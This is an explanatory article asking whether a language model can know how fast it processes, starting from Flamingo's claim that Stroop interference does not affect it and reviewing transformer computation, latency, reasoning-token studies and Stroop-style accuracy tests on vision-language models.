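# Can a language model tell how fast it is processing? Introspection and learned answers in claims about speed

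## What did the model say, and what could the sentence mean?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. People often ask such programs what they can do, how sure they are of an answer, and how quickly they work, and the programs readily reply. A speed claim is a model's statement about how fast it works, how long it took, or whether difficulty slows it. Speed claims are easier to check than most of what a model might output about itself, because anyone can time the answer. However, timing the answer shows only whether the claim is true, not whether the model's actual speed had any part in producing it.

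An early speed claim comes from Flamingo, a visual language model that DeepMind presented in April 2022. Flamingo takes in images mixed with text and writes text in response.

### The Flamingo exchange

In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the model of that name and print a page of sample dialogues. In one dialogue, the user asks Flamingo to read the colour word in each image and then name the colour of the lettering. The user begins with two worked examples, "Purple" in red and "Green" in blue. Flamingo then answers for two more images, giving "Yellow" in green and "Black" in yellow. Small icons mark who is speaking, and their order indicates that only the last two answers are the model's, but a reader who skims the page could easily credit it with all four.

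The user responds with "Well done!", which implies that both answers were right, and asks whether Flamingo knows the name of the test. Flamingo replies that it thinks this is the Stroop test, which is correct. The user then asks how humans perform in it, and Flamingo answers that they are slower when "the color of the word and the color of the word are ..." A reader who knows the test can tell that one of the repeated phrases should refer to the colour that the word names and the other to the colour of the ink. With that correction, the answer is accurate. The user then asks, "How about you?" Flamingo answers, "I am not affected by this difference."

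Alayrac and colleagues label these dialogues as selected samples, so we can't tell from the page how often Flamingo would have produced this answer, or what it would have produced if the user had worded the question differently. They also put a short text before the conversation, omitted from the printed dialogue, that introduces Flamingo as an AI. DeepMind's announcement, *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model* (2022), by Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, shows the exchange under the caption "Passing and identifying the famous Stroop test." It is fair to say that Flamingo identified the test, but whether it passed depends on what the test measures.

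### The human Stroop test

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, the psychologist J. Ridley Stroop (1935) examined how much the habits of reading colour words and naming colours interfere with each other. He printed the words red, blue, green, brown and purple in inks that never matched the word, a hundred to a sheet. In one experiment, 70 undergraduates read the words aloud as fast as they could. They took 2.3 seconds longer per hundred words than with the same words in black, a 5.6 percent increase that Stroop did not consider reliable.

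A second group of 100 students did the opposite task, naming the ink colour and ignoring the word. They also named the same colours printed as solid squares. On average, they took 63.3 seconds to name a hundred squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of a hundred conflicting words. The words took 47 seconds longer, an increase of 74 percent, or nearly half a second per item. Stroop calculated that 99 percent of the group took longer over the conflicting words than the average time for the squares.

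Stroop interference is the loss of speed or accuracy in naming an ink colour when the word spells a different colour. In the 1935 experiment nearly all of it appeared as lost speed, because the students had to correct every error, which took time. On the conflicting sheets, 59 percent of the students left some errors uncorrected, and those students averaged 2.6 in 200 responses. Stroop added a time penalty for each uncorrected error, which raised the average time only from 108.7 to 110.3 seconds.

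MacLeod points out in *The Stroop Effect* that people cannot ignore the word even when told to. Stroop attributed the imbalance to training. People have read words aloud far more often than they have named colours, and a printed word has one habitual response while a colour has several. He then had 32 students practise naming the conflicting inks for eight days. Their times fell by about a third, but some interference remained, and afterwards conflicting ink also slowed their reading of the words. If this account is right, the interference comes from the relative strength of two trained responses. A machine trained much more heavily on words than on ink colours might then show something similar, and being a machine would not in itself be a good reason to expect otherwise.

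### Where the demonstration departs from the test

Flamingo's task resembles the one in the second experiment but lacks its main difficulty, which was that the students had to hold back the word and say only the ink colour. The user asked Flamingo for both, with the word first, so it did not have to suppress the word. Flamingo could still have repeated the word where the ink colour belonged, but both worked examples showed different colours in the two places, which would make that mistake less likely.

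The demonstration also has no baseline. Measuring interference requires comparing conflicting words with squares or matching words. The dialogue included only conflicting words, and Flamingo answered for two of them, while each of Stroop's students named the colors of 200. Alayrac and colleagues report no times for the dialogue.

The two correct answers that remain are weak evidence even about accuracy. The students of 1935 got almost every item right in the end but took 74 percent longer, so they also passed by the caption's standard. Recognising the test is also little indication of performance on it. *AI fails classic attention test*, in PNAS Nexus, describes a January 2025 conversation in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the Stroop test but got only 7 of 10 conflicting items right.

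When Flamingo produced the words "I am not affected", nobody in the conversation had taken measurements that the words could summarise. The user had shown it no timings and no comparison between easy and hard items. If the sentence rests on information about Flamingo's own processing, that information must have come from outside the conversation.

### How a model produces a sentence

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a forward pass, the input runs once through all the model's layers, producing a probability for every token that could come next. The program selects one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs another forward pass on the result. Engineers call this next-token prediction. The sentence "I am not affected by this difference." has seven words and a full stop, so Flamingo needed about eight forward passes to write it, one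 per token.

Alayrac and colleagues write the rule for Flamingo like this:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell},\, x_{\leq \ell})$$

Here $y$ is a text of $L$ tokens, $y_\ell$ is the token at position $\ell$, $y_{<\ell}$ is all the tokens before that position, and $x_{\leq \ell}$ is the images and videos that precede it. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given what precedes it. Training adjusts the model so that texts from the training data receive a high probability. The formula has no term for clock time or for whether a sentence is true. A true sentence can still get a high probability, since plenty of writing is true, but only because it is a likely continuation.

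DeepMind used greedy decoding for the sample dialogues, which means the program took the most probable token at every step. The printed dialogue doesn't show how much more probable those tokens were than the alternatives. A continuation such as "I am slower too" may have been nearly as probable as the printed sentence or far less probable.

Latency is the clock time between sending a request and receiving the answer. It depends on how many forward passes the answer needs and on factors unrelated to the question, such as the hardware, the network and the number of other people using the same server. The user experiences latency directly, but the transcript of a conversation normally contains no trace of it.

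The model's training also matters. DeepMind built Flamingo around Chinchilla, an earlier language model it had trained to continue text. It left Chinchilla's weights unchanged, added new layers that feed in information from images, and trained those layers on web pages, captioned pictures and captioned videos. Flamingo's only preparation for dialogue was the text placed before the conversation. A model of this kind answers a question because an answer is likely to follow a question.

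Developers train most public chatbots further, using example conversations and ratings of their replies, until they respond as an assistant would. This training can shape what a model outputs about itself, whether or not the developers intend it. If a present-day assistant produces "I don't get tired", its developers may have rewarded that kind of sentence. Nobody trained Flamingo to answer questions about itself, so its answer did not come from a company's policy on self-description.

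### What "not affected" could mean

Flamingo's previous answer was about humans being slower, so the natural reading of "I am not affected by this difference" is that conflicting colours do not slow Flamingo down. But the sentence does not mention speed, and readers can interpret it in at least three ways that call for different evidence.

On the latency reading, the model takes no longer to answer about a conflicting word than about a matching one. Someone could settle this by sending many images of both kinds, keeping the answers the same length, and comparing the waiting times.

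On the accuracy reading, Flamingo makes no more mistakes with conflicting words than with matching ones. The experimenter again uses many images of both kinds, but counts errors instead of measuring time.

On the processing reading, the sentence means that the conflict makes no difference to what happens inside the model between the image and the answer. Taken literally, this is almost certainly false, because any change in the image changes the numbers that pass through the layers. A more useful question is whether the conflict itself affects the computation, for instance by raising the probability of the wrong colour. Suppose that Flamingo gives "green" a probability of 0.99 when it sees a green square, but only 0.70 when it sees the word "Yellow" in green, with most of the remainder going to "yellow". (These numbers are invented, as Alayrac and colleagues give none for the dialogue.) Greedy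 decoding would output the right answer, "green", in both cases, and the waiting time could be identical, but the conflict would clearly have affected the computation.

A system can be unaffected in one of these respects and badly affected in another. Stroop's students stayed accurate but slowed down, because their instructions made them put accuracy ahead of speed. If he had allowed them only seven-tenths of a second per item and no corrections, the same interference would presumably have caused errors. Likewise, conflict could not delay a machine that always answers after the same interval, so any harm would appear in its answers or only in its probabilities. Even if timing confirms the model's claim that it is "not affected", the model may still handle conflicting words less well than matching ones.

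### How the sentence could arise

Even after someone has settled which meaning is in question and made the measurement, the origin of the sentence is still unknown. It has three possible origins, each with a familiar counterpart in how people talk.

A learned answer is a reply produced because it fits the prompt and the training text, whatever is happening inside the model. A cashier who is asked "How are you?" will say "Fine, thanks" even with a headache. Similarly, when a person talking with an AI mentions a human weakness, it is unsurprising if the AI's next line disclaims that weakness. Alayrac and colleagues document something like this in Flamingo's descriptions of pictures. When asked what was on a phone's screen, the model answered "A text message from a friend", which was plausible given the question but wrong given the photograph. Alayrac and colleagues suspect that the underlying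 language model's tendencies contribute to such errors. If plausible wording can override a picture in the model's input, it can surely fill the gap when the input contains nothing on the subject.

Self-inference is a reply derived from general knowledge about systems of the model's kind, as an outsider could derive it. Most people have never noticed the blind spot in their own eyes, but someone who has read about the anatomy can correctly say "I have a blind spot", and can say the same of a neighbour on the same grounds. A model whose training text includes descriptions of neural networks could similarly make a claim about its speed by combining a premise about how such networks run with the information that it is one. The claim may be well founded, but an engineer who had never used the model could make it with equal justification.

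Introspection here means a report caused by the internal state it describes, without passing through the model's visible text or general knowledge. Philosophers and AI researchers also use looser and stricter definitions. When a person says that her foot has gone numb, the numbness causes the report. She isn't reciting a stock phrase or working it out from a textbook, and nobody else in the room could have known. For Flamingo's sentence to be introspective, some internal state that varies with how the processing is going would have to influence the choice of words.

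A true sentence can come from any of these. Suppose that conflicting colours really do not delay Flamingo. If the sentence is a learned answer, it is true by luck, like "Fine, thanks" from a cashier who happens to feel fine. If it is self-inference, it is true because the premises about neural networks are correct and apply to Flamingo. If it is introspection, it is true because something in the model registered the absence of a delay and this led to the words. In all three cases the model produces the same seven words, and a stopwatch confirms them.

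The difference shows only when the facts change. Suppose an engineer secretly altered the system so that conflicting images did take twice as long, but left the conversation unchanged. A learned answer would stay the same and would now be false. So would a self-inference, because the general knowledge behind it would not have changed. Only an introspective report could change along with the processing, and even then it might not, because introspection can fail. To tell a learned answer from a self-inference, an experimenter would leave the system alone and change what the model reads about it, for example by adding a statement that this particular system slows down on conflicting images. A self-inference should change to fit the new premise, while a learned answer may well stay the same. But a model could also just repeat the added statement, so the experimenter would want a premise from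 which the answer takes a step or two of reasoning to reach.

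## Does a harder question slow a language model down?

If Flamingo's claim is about latency, testing it requires timing the model on conflicting and matching words. We could predict most of the result from the model's design, because the amount of arithmetic in a forward pass depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, and hardly at all on what the text is about.

### The work behind one token

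Flamingo is a transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, and in the standard design every token passes through all of them. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the token by the layer's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and adds up the results. Each parameter is therefore used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so engineers estimate that a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token. The Chinchilla model inside the largest Flamingo has 70 billion parameters, so it performs about 140 billion operations per token, whether the question is easy or hard.

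Many newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for any one token. A small component in each layer picks a few blocks of parameters, perhaps 8 out of 256, and the program runs only those. The estimate then counts only the active parameters. A difficult token may go to different blocks from an easy one, but it goes to the same number of them, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

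A second cost comes from attention, the step in which each layer compares the current token with all the earlier ones and takes in information from the most relevant. This cost grows with the length of the text. Adding the two together gives approximately

$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2N + 4\,L\,d\,n$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside a layer, and $n$ the number of earlier tokens. For every earlier token, each layer spends about $2d$ operations on the comparison and another $2d$ on taking in the information.

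Chinchilla has 80 layers and uses lists of 8,192 numbers. After 1,000 tokens of text, the attention term is about 2.6 billion operations, less than 2 percent of the total. In a model of the same shape that accepted much longer texts, the term would reach about 262 billion operations after 100,000 tokens, nearly twice as many as the parameters require. A long conversation therefore does slow a model down, but easy text slows it as much as difficult text of the same length.

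Neither term measures difficulty, and Flamingo's use of pictures doesn't change that. Flamingo condenses every image into 64 lists of numbers, whatever the image shows, so an image with a conflicting colour word produces as many lists as one with a matching word.

### From arithmetic to seconds

The user waits for the model to read the prompt and then for it to write the answer:

$$T \approx T_{\text{prompt}} + m \times t$$

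Here $T$ is the latency, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the time needed to read the prompt, $m$ is the number of output tokens and $t$ is the time per output token. The program has the whole prompt at the start, so it can process those tokens in parallel. It has to write the output tokens one after another, because each forward pass needs the token that the previous one produced. For anything longer than a brief reply, writing the output usually takes up most of the latency.

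Suppose that reading a Stroop image and the question takes 0.3 seconds and that each output token takes 0.02 seconds. If "green" is a single token, the answer arrives after 0.32 seconds for the matching word and after 0.32 seconds for the conflicting one. (The 0.3 is invented, but any other figure would also apply to both.)

At the same 50 tokens a second, a model that writes out its working before it answers would take 4 seconds to write 200 tokens for an easy problem and 80 seconds to write 4,000 for a hard one. The user would wait twenty times as long, even though the time per token is the same. A harder question can therefore slow an answer down by raising either the time per token or the number of tokens.

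### Conflict without delay

Easy and hard questions can look different inside the model even though each token takes a fixed amount of computation. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, examined how early in the layers an answer settles. They applied the model's final output step to the intermediate result after each layer, as if the model had ended there. This technique, known as the logit lens, gives a provisional probability for every possible next token at every layer.

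One of their tasks was to name the capital of a country or an American state. For 42 of the 62 places, the wrong answer under comparison was the largest city, such as Chicago for Illinois, where the capital is Springfield. For the other 20, the wrong answer was a less tempting city, such as Marseille for France. Hu and colleagues computed, at each layer $\ell$,

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{wrong})$$

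which is positive when the correct city is ahead. From this they derived two measures. "Change of mind" is large when the wrong answer has a strong lead in some layer and the correct one then overtakes it. "Time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead.

They tested 18 language models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. On the whole, both measures were higher for items with a tempting wrong answer, but change of mind did not follow this pattern in two other tasks, on gender stereotypes and logical syllogisms. OLMo-2 13B, a medium-sized model, gave the higher probability to the largest city in its middle layers and to the capital in later ones. The small GPT-2 gave the higher probability to the largest city throughout, while the very large Llama-3.1 405B gave it to the capital throughout.

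Hu and colleagues also compared measures taken from the layers with human behaviour. In the capitals task, 56 participants typed their answers while the program logged every keystroke, recording accuracy, response times and the number of deletions. Across this and other tasks, including an image task with two vision models, adding measures taken over all the layers often predicted human behaviour better than using the final probabilities alone. Many individual pairings of a model measure with a human measure showed almost no relationship, so the result is a tendency across many comparisons. The logit lens can also mislead, because a model's middle layers were not trained to feed the output step directly. A second method, trained to correct for this, gave similar results on the models where it was available.

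"Time to decision" is a count of layers, though, and the program always runs every layer. If one answer settles at layer 30 of 80 and another at layer 60, the model still outputs both after layer 80. This is why Flamingo's claim could be true on the latency reading and false on the processing reading. The model might also give the tempting wrong answer, which would be an error without a delay. The next section covers how often this happens with colour words.

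### What can change the time per token

Early exit lets a language model answer sooner when it settles on a token early. After certain layers, the program checks whether one token already has a high enough probability, and if so it skips the remaining layers. A token that leaves an 80-layer model at layer 40 takes about half the usual arithmetic. Hu and colleagues mention this technique and suggest that their measures could help improve it. If someone rebuilt Flamingo this way and its answers settled later for conflicting words than for matching ones, it would show Stroop interference in its response times, much as people do.

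Using more layers for some tokens than for others does not always change the processing time. In some designs, each layer processes only a fixed share of the tokens in a text, so one token can pass through more layers than its neighbour while the total computation stays constant. Servers also process tokens from many users together, so a token that finishes early may have to wait for the rest of the group.

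Speculative decoding is another exception, and it leaves the large model itself as it was. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass. This saves time because much of a forward pass goes on fetching parameters from memory, so a check of several tokens takes little longer than the production of one. The program keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that fails the check, and the large model supplies the token after that. With four drafted tokens, each check yields at least one token and at most five. If every drafted token has the same independent chance $a$ of passing, the average is

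$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4 = \frac{1 - a^5}{1 - a}$$

At 80 percent acceptance this comes to about 3.4 tokens per check, and at 50 percent to about 1.9. A 100-token reply then needs about 30 checks in the first case and 52 in the second. If every round takes equally long, the less predictable reply takes 1.7 times as long to write.

A question's difficulty doesn't determine how predictable the text of its answer is. The solution to a hard equation may consist largely of stock phrases and copied symbols that the small model drafts without trouble, while a list of invented surnames is easy to write but nearly impossible for the small model to predict. The method hardly affects the speed of a one-word Stroop answer, because the word arrives after the first check whether the small model drafted it correctly or the large model replaced it.

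The largest differences in speed often come from outside the model. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which take 4 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, 20 on a consumer one with a compressed model, and 8 through an online service with network delays. Providers also sell the same model at several speeds. Changes in server load can easily spoil an experiment. If someone sends all the matching words in the morning and all the conflicting words on a busy afternoon, the delay from the server's load will look like Stroop interference. The experimenter should send the two kinds in random order and repeat them many times.

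### Reasoning models write more

A harder question slows a language model down mainly by leading it to write more tokens. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working, called reasoning tokens, before the final answer. This training rewards correct answers, and a model gets more multi-step problems right when it writes out the steps. Many services hide the working or show only a summary, so a user may wait a minute for a one-word answer without seeing what the model wrote first.

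Models often use far more tokens to reason than to answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) breaks down what models cost to run on a range of benchmarks and reports that, with reasoning switched on, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7 percent of the total. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) compares how models choose components for a mechanical simulation with and without reasoning. Switching reasoning on raised the token count from several dozen to a few thousand, and for some models the running time grew more than tenfold.

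Users can often set how much a model reasons before it answers. *Exstill* (2026) reports that when the effort level of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model, is raised from 25 to 100, its average answer to a problem from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, grows from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. At 50 tokens a second, the average time per problem rises from about a minute and a half to nearly four minutes. Some services choose for the user. OpenAI's GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, partly according to how complex the request is, so a harder question can take longer because a different model answers it.

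Nguyen, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, timed six systems on 1,766 multiple-choice questions about oral and maxillofacial surgery and allowed no explanations in the output. GPT-4o, which writes no reasoning tokens, took a median of 0.2 seconds per question whether its answer was right or wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong, and its times ranged from 0.6 to 15.5 seconds. If the questions a model gets wrong are on average harder for it, difficulty slowed o3 by about a quarter and did not slow GPT-4o.

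The measurement is crude, however. Nguyen and colleagues sent the questions in groups of ten and timed each group, not each question. This would tend to hide a difference between right and wrong answers, so o3's half-second difference is stronger evidence than it would otherwise be, and GPT-4o's lack of any difference is weaker evidence. They suggest that o3 extends its reasoning when its first attempts fail, but they measured only the time. Still, the other systems mostly followed the same pattern. The reasoning versions of Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were slower on the questions they got wrong, and the fast version of Copilot showed no reliable difference. Gemini's fast version did show a difference of about a tenth of a second.

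### Comparisons with human reaction times

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT studied whether reasoning models write more on the problems that take people longer. They gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the model's reasoning tokens. An early version of the paper covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in PNAS covered seven. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers counted tokens because the model's processing time would have depended more on the hardware than on the effort a problem demanded.

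Within each kind of problem, the model tended to produce more tokens on the items that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report an average correlation of 0.57, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that human times account for about a third of the variation in the number of tokens. Between kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, but it is based on only seven points. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens. The ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one, took the most of both.

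Several researchers disputed de Varda and colleagues' conclusions. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) dispute that the extra tokens reflect extra effort on the problem. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of the open model GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found lengthy working for questions as simple as "2 + 2 = ?". They think the model may have learned how much text usually accompanies each kind of problem. Two other critics argued that the written working may not represent the underlying computation, and that two systems can behave alike through different mechanisms. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in processing demands, not a shared mechanism.

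This dispute matters a good deal for psychology but much less for waiting time. If a model pads its working with useless text on hard problems, the user waits for the padding too. Evidence that length does not follow difficulty would matter for waiting time, but the results on that are mixed.

Hu and Wang tested two sizes of GPT-OSS on six of the tasks, with 448 items in all, at three effort settings. The correlation between tokens and human times was positive in every task at every setting, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91. They also compared easier and harder arithmetic, such as problems with two numbers and with three, or sums with and without carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens on average for the harder version, although many of the differences were small. This counts against the idea that a model merely matches its token count to the type of problem, since all of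 these items were arithmetic.

Hu and Wang's main conclusion, that the effort setting does not alter the match with people, is harder to assess. The setting barely changed the length of the working on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere, so there was little change in length that could have affected the match. They infer that the setting works as an upper limit and that the model learned in training how much to write for each problem. This is compatible with DeepSeek's much larger change on competition problems, where the model is more likely to reach a limit.

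A model might still have learned which forms of arithmetic or logic look hard and written more for those. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to remove such cues by using short stories in which the solver picks the better of two explanations. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The right answer is the phone. Nothing in the item's form indicates how hard it is.

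Arthur collected answers and reaction times from 120 people, each of whom saw 40 of the 160 items. He correlated the times with the number of reasoning tokens that seven models used, controlling for item length because longer items take longer to read. The correlations ran from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B, so human times accounted for 5 to 30 percent of the variation in token counts. When he ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times per item with some randomness and averaged the token counts, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The token count of a single run therefore seems to be a noisy measure of how hard the item was.

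He also included DeepSeek-V3, which has no built-in reasoning stage, and told it to think step by step. Its correlation was 0.20, the lowest of all, but the difference from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 could be due to chance. So a model does not need special training to write more on harder items, as long as the prompt lets it write out its reasoning.

Other tasks do not show this pattern. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that, in a test with 50 made-up words, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more for the items that took people longer. The reasoning models as a group did not, and the study concludes that output length does not generally track human response time on this kind of task. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers research in which models sometimes wrote more on easier problems, though the benchmark began from only 40 tasks and included no proprietary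 models. On this evidence, reasoning models usually write more on harder problems within familiar kinds of reasoning, but the wait for an answer is not a reliable guide to the difficulty of a single question.

### Which systems the claim fits

If Flamingo's claim is about latency, it is nearly true of its short answers. The model receives conflicting and matching words at the same size, answers each with one word, and does the same arithmetic for both in its fixed stack of layers. Some colour names may need more tokens than others, and a busy server may delay any answer, but neither depends on the conflict. This is a prediction from the design. A timing experiment could still reveal some quirk of the software, but it would be surprising if the conflict itself added any noticeable time.

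The same holds for a present-day chatbot without reasoning tokens, if it is limited to one-word answers. When the chatbot can give explanations, a harder question will often get a longer reply, and the user will wait longer for it to finish.

The general claim that difficulty does not slow a language model down is false for reasoning models. Even a small difficulty can delay them. Stroop's students took nearly half a second longer per item when the word conflicted with the ink, which is about the time a model running at 50 tokens a second needs to write 24 extra tokens. A reasoning model would therefore show the human delay if it wrote one sentence to separate the word from the ink only when the two conflicted. If a service routes requests to either a fast model or a reasoning model under the same product name, the claim may hold for one question and fail for the next.

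## Do models make more mistakes when word and colour conflict?

Even if conflicting words do not delay Flamingo, its claim could still be false if read as a claim about accuracy. Researchers have given later models much longer versions of the Stroop test, and many of those models made more mistakes on conflicting words, sometimes far more.

### Five kinds of list

In a 2026 PNAS Nexus study, Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed images of coloured lists to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and told the models either to read the words or to name the colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, describes five kinds of list, each with one to forty items. In matching lists, every word appeared in the colour it named. In conflicting lists, every word appeared in a different colour, and mixed lists contained both kinds of word.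 Neutral lists contained office-related words, and X lists contained only strings of the letter X.

According to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly on conflicting lists of five words, 57 percent on lists of ten, 22 percent on lists of twenty and 15 percent on lists of forty. Claude's accuracy fell more slowly, to 76 percent at twenty words and 24 percent at forty. People stay at around 95 percent even in tests that last up to an hour. Dolan reports that on lists of one or five words, which are the closest to Flamingo's task, both models performed much as people do, with only a slight dip when the colours conflicted.

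Converted from percentages to numbers of words, GPT-4o's average scores were about 4.6 right out of five, 5.7 out of ten, 4.4 out of twenty and 6 out of forty. It named roughly five colours correctly however long the list was. This would happen if it named the first few colours and then switched to reading the words, but the percentages alone don't show where in the list the errors fell. Claude got about 15 right out of twenty and only 10 out of forty, so it seems to have missed some answers in the longer list that it would have got right in the shorter one.

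Mixed lists were harder still. PNAS Nexus reports that accuracy on their conflicting items dropped to nearly zero. Dolan gives 1 percent for GPT-4o at twenty and forty words and 10 percent for Claude at forty. He attributes these figures to conflicting lists, but they probably belong to the mixed ones, since they are well below the other published figures. Mixed lists may be harder because reading the word gives the right answer for every matching item. After a few of those, the model's output looks just like a transcript of the words, so the most likely continuation is the next word in the list.

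### Interference or some other failure?

A model could fail on a long conflicting list for reasons other than Stroop interference. It might skip an item, which would put all its later answers one place out, or it might be unable to make out the colours of small letters in a crowded image. The other kinds of list help to rule out these explanations.

Matching lists test whether the model keeps its place. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes accuracy on them as "excellent" even as the lists got longer, and word reading as nearly perfect throughout. So the models could work through forty items in order. But matching lists can't show that a model sees the colours, because it could get full marks by reading the words and ignoring the ink.

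The X lists fill that gap because they have colours to name but no words to read. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, each string had as many letters as a colour word, so the amount of coloured print was about the same. The models were completely correct only on these lists, so they could see the colours and keep their place at the same time, and the presence of words lowered their accuracy. Neutral lists narrow the cause further, because their office words give the model something to read but don't name a rival colour. TechRadar quotes the paper as finding that models performed worse on conflicting lists than on matching or neutral ones.

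heise also reports a drop on matching lists at forty words. Reading and colour naming give the same answer there, so interference can't explain it, and some of the loss on the longest conflicting lists may have the same unknown cause. It must be a small part, though, if accuracy on matching lists was still excellent.

The type of error is also informative. A model that had lost its place would effectively be guessing, and with, say, six colours it would be right about one time in six. A model that read out the words would always be wrong on conflicting items. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Supplementary Materials*, described accuracy as falling "toward chance levels", whereas the abstract published in 2026 describes a "near-total performance collapse". GPT-4o's 15 percent at forty words could come from guessing, or from naming a few colours correctly and then reading the words. The near-zero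 scores in mixed lists are too low for guessing, and the obvious explanation is that the models consistently read the words.

Without controls like these, a colour test can mislead. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) presents a benchmark with 59 colour names, including "Denim", "Glaucous" and "Verdigris", on which models did badly even without a conflicting word. When the researchers showed three models plain patches of colour with no text, all three scored below 12 percent. With 11 basic colours, two of them scored between 91 and 100 percent. They could see the colours but answered "blue" where the benchmark's answer was "denim". The researchers tried several remedies, but some interference remained. Even in the best result on the harder items, the misleading words caused an error rate of 12.5 percent.

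A model may also pay less attention to an image as its own text gets longer. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) found this in reasoning models that work with images. The models wrote that they were checking the picture again but relied on what they had already written. An explicit instruction from the user to look again restored much of their accuracy. A model's text also grows as it names forty colours, so a similar effect could have contributed to the failures on long lists. It can't be the whole explanation, because the X lists required just as many answers.

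### CLIP and the pull of written words

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, before Flamingo, had the same problem. It does not write text but scores how well a caption fits an image. When researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Later studies gave CLIP the Stroop test itself. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) used 495,000 images, showing 11 colour names, each in 10 conflicting colours on 9 backgrounds, with 500 variations in font, size and position. CLIP picked the right ink colour for only 16.7 percent of the images with a white background. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar figure, 15.9 percent, on a separate set of about 23,000 images with 10 ink colours, where guessing would give 10 percent. When the captions described the word instead, CLIP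 was right 99.5 percent of the time. Word and colour conflicted in all but ten of those images, so this set can't show how well CLIP names ink colours without a conflict.

Stroop could tell his students to ignore the word, but nobody can give CLIP that instruction. CLIP only scores how well a caption fits a picture, and a caption about the colour green fits a picture of the word "green" quite well, whatever the ink. Its errors show that written words can dominate a model's representation of an image even when the model has no instructions to follow. Flamingo could have the same weakness, because Alayrac and colleagues trained its image component in a similar way, by matching pictures with captions. However, its two correct answers show that information about the ink got through at least twice.

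### Conflict without pictures

For some models, the trouble disappears when the test is given in text, as it would if image processing were the only source. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) tested two models with prompts that name a word and the colour of ink it is printed in, then ask for the ink colour. Both models got every item right. But this task is much easier, because the answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to copy the correct one of two words.

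*CogBattery* (2026) found a large effect in a text-only comparison of many language models with people. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6 percent on matching items to 55.5 percent on conflicting ones, while people's fell only from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 37.6 percent of the time, so more than four-fifths of their errors were true interference errors. The effect appeared in every model family but was much weaker in models with at least 27 billion parameters. For these larger models, the effect exceeded the human level by only 8.9 percentage points, and only four of the nine showed this excess.

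Models have had similar trouble with a related test, the flanker task, in which the participant responds to the middle letter of a string such as "XXCXX" and ignores its neighbours. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy when the neighbours called for the same response as the middle letter, and about 40 to 60 percent when they called for the other one. People score 93 to 96 percent. There were only two possible responses, so the models did about as well as random guessing. If they had responded to the neighbouring letters instead, they would have scored close to zero.

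### Is the cause built into transformers?

Patel and his co-authors think their results reveal a limit of the transformer design. People can hold on to a goal and block a habitual response, an ability that psychologists call executive control. Patel told Dolan that a transformer has no separate mechanism for this, and that its attention step can impose only a "soft constraint" on reading. The arithmetic of attention shows what he means. Each layer gives every token $i$ a score $s_i$ for relevance and converts the scores into weights:

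$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights add up to 1 and none is ever exactly zero, so a distracting token always keeps some influence. Longer text can also dilute the instruction to name the colour. Suppose the instruction counts as one token with a score of 3, and each competing token has a score of 0. The instruction gets 80 percent of the weight with five competitors, but 33 percent with forty. (These scores are invented, and a real model has many attention steps.) An X list would dilute the instruction in the same way, but it has no colour words that could prompt a wrong answer.

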